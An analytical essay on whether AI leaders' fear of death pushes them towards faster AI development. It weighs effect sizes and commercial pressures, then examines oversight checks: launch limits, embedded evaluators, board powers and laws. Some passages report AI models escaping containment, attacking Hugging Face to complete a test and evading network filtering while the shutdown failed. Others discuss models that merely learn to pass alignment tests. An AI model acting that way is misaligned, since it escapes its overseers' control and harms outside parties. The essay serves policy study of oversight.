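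Becker's clearest example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who hopes that people will live forever by uploading their minds to computers. Becker says Kurzweil is also trying to bring back his dead father as an AI "Dad Bot". This comes from a reviewer's summary of Becker's description, so it is weaker evidence than Kurzweil's own words. Terror management theory also treats belief in literal immortality as a defence against the fear of death, and someone with that belief would have a reason to want the technology quickly.

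The argument is much less convincing as an account of AI leaders in general. Musk is one of the main targets of *More Everything Forever*, yet he has said repeatedly that very long lives would be bad for society. Amodei believes that AI could cure most diseases within ten years and still wants to slow down. One review excerpted on Book Marks praises the book but objects that most technologists are not as blinkered as Becker sometimes seems to suggest.

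Even if leaders expect very powerful AI partly because the idea comforts them, they could still be right, and they also have ordinary reasons to expect it. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) agrees with Becker that some technology billionaires overestimate their own abilities and ignore their critics. But he argues that Becker is wrong to dismiss superintelligence as imaginary, because AI could become dangerous without copying the human brain. Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up its own development, which makes Wood's position look stronger.

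Wood's reply is mostly about whether superintelligence is possible, so it doesn't refute what Becker says about motives. Ćirković (2026) objects in *The penalty of Adams* that Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while wanting regulation to stop companies from building it. This objection is weak, because companies that chase an impossible goal could still waste money and do harm.

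Both critics also speculate about motives. Wood thinks the book satisfies its readers' desire to scorn the rich, and Ćirković suggests that something, perhaps the rise of private space companies, terrified Becker into writing propaganda. They offer no more evidence for these explanations than Becker does for his, which shows how easily people on either side can attribute their opponents' beliefs to hidden emotions.

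Harris thinks some leaders would find even human extinction bearable if they had built the digital "God" that replaced humanity. If so, wanting a legacy would no longer give them a reason to avoid extinction. But this is his interpretation, and he doesn't quote any leader who holds this view.

### Why quotations can't show cause

Anyone who looks for remarks about death will probably find some. If a leader mentions death in one interview in fifty, someone who reads 200 of that leader's interviews has about a 98% chance of finding at least one mention (1 − 0.98^200). A chapter of these quotations would look like evidence of a preoccupation with death, even though the leader rarely talked about it.

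Even in a fair sample, remarks about death would be evidence that fear makes leaders favour speed only if leaders who want speed made such remarks more often than leaders who want caution. Amodei and Altman both lost their fathers, but so have many people their age, whether they run companies, campaign against AI or do neither. To learn anything from these losses, an investigator would have to list all the leaders who matter, record what each had said and experienced, and classify their decisions about AI without knowing which leaders had talked about death.

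Leaders also choose what to tell an audience. Son was speaking to shareholders whose patience he needed. Amodei mentioned his father in 2025 to show critics that he understood the benefits of AI, and in 2026 to introduce an essay asking companies to delay some of them. Both men may have been entirely sincere, but even a true story told to support a decision may not have influenced it.

The quotations would be more useful as a basis for predictions. If Son is in a hurry because his life is limited, he should become more impatient as he ages, even when SoftBank has no financial reason to hurry. If Amodei wants to slow down for the reasons he gives, he should want to speed up again once safety work has caught up, and news about his health should not change the pace he wants.

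## How much could fear of death move decisions about AI speed, compared with other pressures?

Fear of death probably affects the speed of AI much less than money, competition and confidence in safety work do. If its effects are as small as the better laboratory evidence suggests, it would change between one in 80 and one in 25 evenly balanced decisions. The leading AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, and safety incidents explain the timing better than anything known about their leaders' mortality. But the slowdowns show that leaders have some freedom to choose their pace, so a personal motive could still influence it.

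### Tipping a close decision

Suppose a leader is evenly split between a fast option, such as starting a large training run now, and a slow one, such as waiting for better monitoring. Their inclination varies a little from day to day with the latest test result or conversation. Assume that it follows a bell curve and that they choose the fast option whenever it is above the midpoint. If fear of death shifts the whole curve towards speed by d standard deviations, the chance of choosing fast becomes Φ(d), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d:

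Φ(0.03) ≈ 51%, Φ(0.1) ≈ 54%, Φ(0.75) ≈ 77%.

A d of 0.03 is close to the estimates from Many Labs 4, and 0.1 is the middle of the range that fits most of the corrected laboratory evidence. The last figure is roughly the old published average of r = .35, which converts to a d of about 0.75 with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

The same shifts make less difference to a leader who already has a strong preference for the slow option.

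| Chance of choosing fast without the shift | With d = 0.03 | With d = 0.1 | With d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 54% | 77% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 12% | 30% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 6% |

The biggest assumption is that fear of death favours speed, when it could also favour caution. If fear pushed half the leaders towards speed and half towards caution, it could change many individual decisions but leave the average pace about the same.

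The calculation also uses values of d from experiments that compared different people, but applies them to changes in one person's view. One person's view of a question probably varies less than opinions do across a group of students. If it varied half as much, a d of 0.1 would become 0.2, and the chance of choosing fast would be 58% instead of 54%. So these figures are only a rough guide to the possible size of the effect.

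Other differences would probably make the effect smaller, because the students answered once, within minutes and without advice, while executives often revisit a question for weeks. If a leader made 20 evenly balanced decisions in a year and a reminder of death affected only one of them, a d of 0.1 would add 0.04 fast choices on average. If the same shift affected all 20, it would add 0.8. A lasting fear of death could affect every decision in this way, but the experiments don't set an upper limit on the size of its effect or on the effect of calculated self-interest.

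### Money and rivals

A chief executive with no fear of death would still have strong financial reasons to hurry. 刘晓洁 (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. Companies also commit to large bills in advance. Yicai reported in August that Anthropic had signed a $10 billion computing agreement. A company usually has to pay for reserved computing power whether or not it is training anything, so a pause can be expensive even if no customer notices it.

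Anthropic then raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Public shareholders will expect a return on that money. Before the offering, Karpf (2026) complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself.

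Competition further discourages slowing down, because a company that waits alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He hopes to counter it with a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract good employees. But he admits in his November essay that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

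OpenAI's leaders have asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. The same week, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* in Axios. If Altman would slow down further once his rivals did, competition does more than impatience to keep him from slowing down now. Agreeing on a joint pause may also be legally risky. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

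Rivalry between countries adds a similar pressure. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also describes a growing national stake in having the most capable systems.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that people at AI companies now often say China will build superintelligence if they don't, but that this wasn't the reason they gave when OpenAI began. It suggests that China may be a justification they found later. That seems plausible for why people founded these companies, but less convincing for their decisions in 2026, since a reason adopted late can still influence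 those decisions.

### Inevitability, confidence and the choice of founders

Some leaders hurry because they think AI is coming anyway. The same supplement quotes Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the film *Terminator* real. He then decided it would happen with or without him, and he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. This is a clear change towards speed, and the reason Musk gave had nothing to do with how long he expects to live.

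Believing that AI is inevitable is a stronger reason to continue if a leader also trusts their own company more than its rivals. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by stopping alone. The argument depends on those two numbers, which a leader who is too proud of their own company could easily get wrong, and on the assumption that one company's stopping would not persuade any other to stop.

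Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* contrasts Amodei's earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of civilisational catastrophe with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The supplement explains the difference by saying that people who constantly discuss such odds get used to them, and that people attempting something new tend to underestimate how much can go wrong.

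The supplement also suggests that many AI leaders accept the danger as an idea without feeling it, and that they can talk calmly about human extinction because they have never vividly imagined their own friends and families dying. If so, their problem would be too little fear of death, at least of death from AI. The supplement presents this as a guess and offers no measurements of what leaders feel.

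Finally, the people who end up running AI companies were probably unusual to begin with. Someone convinced in 2015 that superintelligence would kill everyone had little reason to found a company to build it, so founders were more likely to be optimistic or comfortable with risk. The supplement says that nobody who thought alignment might be as hard as a rocket launch founded OpenAI. That claim comes from committed opponents of building superintelligence and rests on their experience of knowing many of the people involved. Still, some selection of this kind seems very likely, and it would make AI leaders bolder than the general public even if both groups feared death equally.

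### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI's August pause came after two of its models escaped from a test in July, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them complete the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Liu Xiaojie reports that Altman also said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

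The September pause had a more immediate cause, a failure of OpenAI's security controls. On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the company's network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and tested them further.

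Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was different because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

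On the same day, November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. So far, they have offered to slow down under certain conditions, while companies have already given something up through the pauses and the training delay.

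The delays may have gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI was rapidly improving itself, then by the model's estimate, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

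Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a higher figure but still calls the offer inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models would lead to AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. The company would then gain 84 days. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Lifland is warmer about the wait but believes that making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China.

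Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Some of the internet users Liu Xiaojie quotes suspected that OpenAI's August pause was marketing, or that safety could become a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when, Siddiqui reports, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company short of chips loses less by pausing, since it can use some of them to serve customers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That gives some protection against an outright lie, but an employee would have little to expose if a pause was both useful for safety and commercially convenient.

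We can use Lifland's estimates to express the effect of fear in time instead of percentages. If a d of 0.1 makes an evenly split leader about four percentage points more likely to reject a delay, the average loss is about 4% of whatever that delay would have gained.

| What the slow option would gain | Average loss with d = 0.03 | With d = 0.1 | With d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.5 days, as with Anthropic's training delay | 43 minutes | 2.4 hours | 16 hours |
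| About 2 months, as with a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days | 17 hours | 2.4 days | 16 days |
| 5 years, as an example of the long slowdown Lifland wants | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 16 months |

No company head could decide alone on either of the larger delays. But the table shows that the effect of fear depends on which delay leaders are considering. Even a strong fear of death would shorten a delay like Anthropic's by less than a day, while a weak one could shorten a long international slowdown by months.

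### What would each explanation have predicted?

Money and competition do not seem to completely determine the pace of AI. OpenAI paused in August even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue and its investors were unhappy, and Constantin reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost". The evidence fits a weaker claim much better, that companies will slow down alone only when this does little harm to their business, and will ask for anything longer to apply to everyone. Consistent with this, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait by itself and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of all frontier companies. Pausing may also have protected OpenAI's business, since the Hugging Face attack had led to a Senate investigation.

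If rivalry with China limits how long American companies will delay, their delays should be short compared with America's lead, and six weeks is well within a lead of 6 to 12 months. But rivalry alone doesn't explain why the companies slowed down in the second half of 2026 rather than the first. RogerDearnaley suggests that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. He offers no evidence, but his suggestion would explain the timing.

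Someone who believed that AI was inevitable should see little point in pausing alone, so OpenAI's unilateral pauses count against that belief as an explanation. They count only partly, because they also protected OpenAI and other organisations from OpenAI's models.

A loss of confidence in safety work best explains the timing. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a containment failure, and the company used them to improve monitoring, alignment and security. Anthropic's delay fits this explanation less well, though in September Amodei had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down and had urged every company to act as though it had been the one attacked.

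How companies select founders cannot explain a change of pace, because the founders were the same people in July as in August. Lasting death anxiety and the desire for a legacy cannot explain it either. These factors may still help explain why the delays were so short. Showing that a momentary reminder of death played a part would require evidence of an event in a leader's own life that fits the dates better than the incidents do.

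A leader who weighs the risks and wants to live long enough for AI to cure ageing should also respond to bad safety news, so the pauses do not rule out that motive. In the earlier example of a leader with 15 years left, raising the estimated risk from 25% to 50% turned an almost immediate launch into a wait of about 3.5 years. A leader who pauses for a few weeks could therefore be hoping AI will save them, fearing it will kill them, or not thinking about death at all.

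These comparisons are rough because they involve only a handful of decisions at two companies, and because incidents, public criticism and financial pressure all increased at about the same time. But they show that the leaders could have gone somewhat faster or slower. If the market had fully determined the schedule, their fear of death could not have affected it.

### When one leader's motive could matter most

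A personal motive has the most influence when one person has the final say. If someone is equally likely to choose speed or caution, and fear of death shifts them towards speed by d = 0.1, their chance of choosing speed rises from 50% to 54%. If that person is one of five who decide by majority vote, and the other four are also equally likely to choose either option, the chance of a fast decision rises to only about 51.5%, because one person's vote matters only when the other four divide two against two, which happens 6 times in 16. Founders of AI companies may have much more power than one vote in five. Yicai reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders shares with extra voting rights before the company went public.

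Advisers don't protect against a leader's motive if they share it. If fear shifts all five people by d = 0.1, the chance of a fast decision rises to about 57%, higher than if any one of them decided alone. With the old laboratory average of d = 0.75, it would be 92%, compared with 60% if only one of the five were affected. A majority vote tends to cancel out individual biases but amplifies shared ones. AI companies may be prone to this because they attract people who believe in their mission. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. A company whose leaders talked about curing ageing could attract staff who were just as hopeful of being cured.

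The decision also has to be close for fear of death to change it. When OpenAI's research model escaped in September, the case for a pause was strong enough that a slight preference for speed would probably have made no difference. Such a preference could matter more if the safety tests were ambiguous and a rival was about to release a similar model. Time pressure would increase its effect, because colleagues would have less chance to notice a weak argument or ask for another test. But the chief executive may not be involved in the fastest decisions. In September, an employee acknowledged the alert within three minutes, and someone eventually stopped the run by hand.

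All four conditions could hold at once if a company built a superintelligent system and had to decide how long to study it before using it. In Bostrom's scenarios, this is often the most valuable time to pause. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is in effect heading for such a decision, because it is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and would then use its lead to pause for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A few people who had worked together for years might then have to choose between releasing a system that could extend their lives and waiting while a competitor caught up.

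## Which institutional checks would limit the influence of one leader's fear of death?

A company can limit the influence of its leader's fear of death without knowing whether the leader is afraid. It needs launch conditions written in advance, several people who can each block a launch, and outsiders who can see the evidence and publish what they find. The leading AI companies had some of these checks in place by December 2026, but mostly as promises that they could later withdraw.

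The right check depends on which effect of the fear of death is the concern. A two-week wait might be enough to counter a passing bias after a funeral, but it would do nothing about a leader who has hoped for twenty years to see superintelligence in their lifetime and can argue for it calmly.

### When does explaining a decision improve it?

Companies often try to prevent rash decisions by making people justify them. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it helps only under certain conditions. People thought more self-critically mainly when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves. Accountability worked best when people didn't know what the audience wanted to hear, and when the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared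 about accuracy and how people reached their decisions.

Making leaders justify their decisions to a board can do harm. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to drift towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for arguments to defend what they did. Both are likely at an AI company whose chief executive has announced a release date. A board that asks for reasons the day before will probably hear a polished case for launching. It would learn more by asking months earlier, before testing starts, which results would make the chief executive wait.

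On this evidence, shareholders are a poor check on the influence of a leader's fear of death. A stock-market listing makes a leader answerable to many more people, but the leader already knows what most of them want, and they care more about results than about how the leader reached a decision.

*Terror Management and Cognitive-Experiential Self-Theory* (Simon, Greenberg and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which a reminder of death led people to defend their worldview when the setting encouraged them to go with their gut, but not when it encouraged them to think analytically. If that result holds, a written memo and a second meeting might remove most of a momentary bias. But terror management research has replicated badly, and the bias may be close to zero anyway, which is a reason to choose simple remedies, such as a short wait and a colleague who can take over for a few weeks.

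The effect of a bereavement on a leader's decisions would outlast a short wait. Chief executives who lost a parent were still making fewer acquisitions three years later, and no company would suspend its leader's authority for that long.

### Limits and approvals

A launch limit states in advance which test results would rule out a launch. If the company sets it before the leader's diagnosis, the diagnosis can't have influenced it. But a lasting motive, such as a long-held fear of death, could still have influenced the limit if the leader helped to choose it. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's model, a selfish leader with 15 years left would launch at a 25% risk of killing everyone, while someone with 40 years left would wait until the risk fell to 11%. Someone other than the leader should therefore set the limit.

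Loosening the limit should also be harder than tightening it. For example, a company could require a 90-day wait before loosening any rule but let stricter rules apply at once. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is defensible, since one company holding back alone may not make the world much safer. But it also gives an impatient leader an argument for loosening the rules just when a rival has moved ahead.

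Measurement is a harder problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. A leader who can't change the limit can therefore dispute the measurement instead. The rules need to specify who makes the decision when a result is ambiguous, and it should not be the person who wants to launch.

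Requiring every approver to agree reduces the influence of any one person much more than a majority vote does. Suppose three approvers judge independently, and each wrongly approves an unsafe system 20% of the time. The chance that all three approve it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

| Chance of approving | One approver | Three approvers who must all agree |
|---|---|---|
| A safe system | 90% | 73% |
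| An unsafe system | 20% | 0.8% |
| An unsafe system, if one approver always says yes | 100% | 4% |
| An unsafe system, if every approver always says yes | 100% | 100% |

With three approvers, a leader who is desperate to launch raises the chance of a bad launch from 0.8% to 4%. If the leader decided alone, it would rise from 20% to 100%. But the group also turns down more than a quarter of the safe systems.

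These figures hold only if the three approvers judge independently. If they all rely on the same misleading test report, they will tend to make the same mistake, and if the chief executive appoints them, they may share the chief executive's hopes. Giving each approver different evidence and a different person to report to would help more than adding a fourth approver of the same kind.

### Embedded evaluators

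An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators in September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wanted them to report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. This could help whatever the leader's motive, because an evaluator can notice that a company has skipped a test without knowing why its leader was in a hurry.

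Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

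METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

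A British parliamentary committee then asked about the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide it, even to the committee. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She also summarised the central finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

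Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since publishing its methods could speed up the whole race. But the company being assessed also decides which evidence the public sees. A government body that could read the full report in confidence would be a better judge of which redactions were necessary.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could affect a launch decision more than a redaction, because a critical report published after the launch can't prevent it.

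Funding is another difficulty. In its October announcement, Anthropic required evaluators to be independent and said they should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that this work has no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

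Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have to step aside.

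Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a launch. But Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which give METR some influence by letting it publish without a veto. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access just before a disputed launch, its directors, customers and employees would have good reason to ask why.

Cotra makes a different argument for letting outsiders in, which is that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI as much as anyone but don't stand to gain nearly as much as company employees from going faster. This is true of money and prestige but much less true of a longer life, since a 70-year-old professor with no shares would benefit from a cure for ageing as much as a 70-year-old chief executive. Rules against owning equity don't remove the desire to live longer, although a team with an ordinary range of ages would probably reduce its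 influence.

### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI also said in November that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews create a written record and divide one large decision into smaller ones, so an impatient leader would have to get a weak argument past reviewers more than once.

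But the people who write a safety case usually know which conclusion the company wants, and Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability does little good under those conditions. Cotra thinks companies' current safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, so the industry needs much more concrete evidence before it can audit anything properly. She wants evaluators to develop their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, as scientists do, and to publish enough for readers to form their own view.

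A company could adopt part of this immediately by paying a second team to write the case against launching. The board would read the cases for and against, and the chief executive could not withhold either.

### What a board can do

OpenAI's board has already tried the most drastic check, dismissal. On November 17, 2023, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company removed Sam Altman as CEO, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

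The dispute over Altman's firing shows how weak a board's legal power can be when staff and investors side with the leader, although it was not about his mortality. Employees also had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors had explained very little in public, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check.

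Refusing one launch should be easier for a board than dismissing a founder. Nobody has to resign, and directors can justify the decision to staff if they can point to a published limit and a failed test. They also need to know about the launch in time to refuse it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its nonprofit's safety committee could halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Anthropic created a trust in 2023 whose members hold no shares in the company, and the trust has gained the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. Neither arrangement has yet been publicly tested by a founder insisting on a launch that the directors refused.

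### The White House accord and the law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, combines several of these checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should then assess those controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

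The last part is the most useful against a chief executive's private motive. If auditors report directly to the directors, the chief executive can't soften the findings before the directors see them. But the accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risks for reporting serious dangers. A company that ignores a launch limit in its framework is therefore breaking the law.

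The law has two weaknesses as a check on a leader. A company has 30 days after significantly changing its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so a leader could loosen a limit, launch, and explain afterwards. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, which OpenAI took in as revenue about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

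The European Union's AI Act is a stronger check. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $800 million for a company that earned OpenAI's second-quarter revenue in all four quarters. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. Such an order would not stop a launch elsewhere, and it might come too late if the model were dangerous from the first day.

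Amodei wants US federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing. He would mostly let states go further than the federal law. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the legislation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

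The threat of punishment after a launch is an especially weak deterrent for a leader who hopes AI will save their life. If superintelligence works, a fine will seem minor compared with several more decades of life, and the leader may not care about money at all. If it kills everyone, there will be no court to impose a fine. So someone has to be able to prevent the launch.

### Longevity investments, succession and the public

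An AI leader who owns part of a company developing anti-ageing drugs has an ordinary financial conflict of interest. The leader should disclose the stake to the board and stay out of decisions that could affect its value, such as a partnership between the two companies or early access to a new model. Directors already handle other outside investments this way.

Barring a leader who invests in longevity from every launch decision would go too far. Such investments are poor evidence of wanting faster AI, and a rule based on them would miss a leader who was terrified of dying but had no longevity investments.

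Succession planning deals with illness more directly. The board could name a deputy in advance to take over launch decisions if the chief executive is in hospital or on medical leave. A doctor could tell the board whether the chief executive is fit to work, without naming the disease. A trusted successor might also reduce the urge to hurry, because a leader who thinks nobody else can finish the work has a reason to finish it before they die. A fixed retirement date could have the opposite effect, because a leader who wanted the credit might rush to launch before leaving.

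Giving younger people a say would counter the difference in self-interest between generations. In the earlier example, a person with 60 years left would wait about six years longer than one with 15. A company or government could recruit a few hundred people by lot, with the same mix of ages as the population, give them time with experts who disagree, and publish their view on how much risk is acceptable. The group should include people who are old or seriously ill, since Bostrom worried that healthy decision-makers would ignore them. The panel could advise, but it could not consent to the risk for eight billion people.

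### A launch above the limit

Suppose David, 66, runs a large American AI company with a safety committee like OpenAI's and evaluators like Anthropic's. Last year the company said in its published framework that it would not launch a model that escaped its monitoring in more than 1 in 1,000 test runs. The new model escaped 32 times in 10,000 runs. A model exactly at the limit would average 10 escapes and would exceed 20 in fewer than 1 in 500 such tests, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

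David has just learned that he has serious heart disease and has told nobody at work. He argues that the tests were unrealistic, that a rival will launch within a month, and that the limit should be 5 in 1,000. Each argument could be correct.

| Who | Would they know the result? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Yes | Object, or report a serious danger to the state with legal protection |
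| Internal advisory group | Yes | Recommend against launching, which David can overrule |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the test is within their agreed scope | Warn the board, and publish subject to redactions and any delay |
| Board safety committee | Only if someone tells it | Forbid the launch |
| California's attorney general | Possibly, from a report or an employee | Seek a fine if the company broke its framework |
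| European Commission | Possibly, from the company's reports | Fine the company, or restrict the model in the EU |

Only the board committee could reliably stop David before the launch, but it would learn the result only if someone told it. If David changed the framework first, California might not be able to fine the company. If he gave the model to the company's own researchers instead of launching it publicly, the European Commission might have nothing to withdraw from the market.

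Small changes to the rules would make David's plan much harder. The testing team could send its results to the committee and David at the same time. A 90-day wait before any looser limit took effect would extend past the rival's launch, which David is using as his reason to hurry. The evaluators could have the right to immediately publish one sentence stating that the model had failed a published limit. That sentence would reveal no technical secrets, and METR was already free to share its broadest conclusions about Anthropic.

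If David still refused to back down, the committee might face an employee revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. It would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were, because it could show employees a limit that David himself had accepted and a count of 32 escapes, without having to tell anyone about his heart.

### Could the checks fail, or make things worse?

The committee may share David's motive. Directors of large American companies are in their sixties on average, so they have fewer years left than many of the founders they supervise. If they considered only their own interests, a typical director would be more impatient for a cure than Amodei, who is in his early forties. This is the best argument for including younger directors and for letting a body outside the company share the power to refuse.

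Too many checks could also cause harm by delaying a system that was safe enough to use. People who can refuse a launch may be blamed if they approve one that ends in disaster, but they are rarely blamed if patients die waiting for a treatment. A refusal should therefore come with written reasons, an expiry date, and a description of the evidence that would change the decision, so that the approvers have to justify caution as David has to justify speed.

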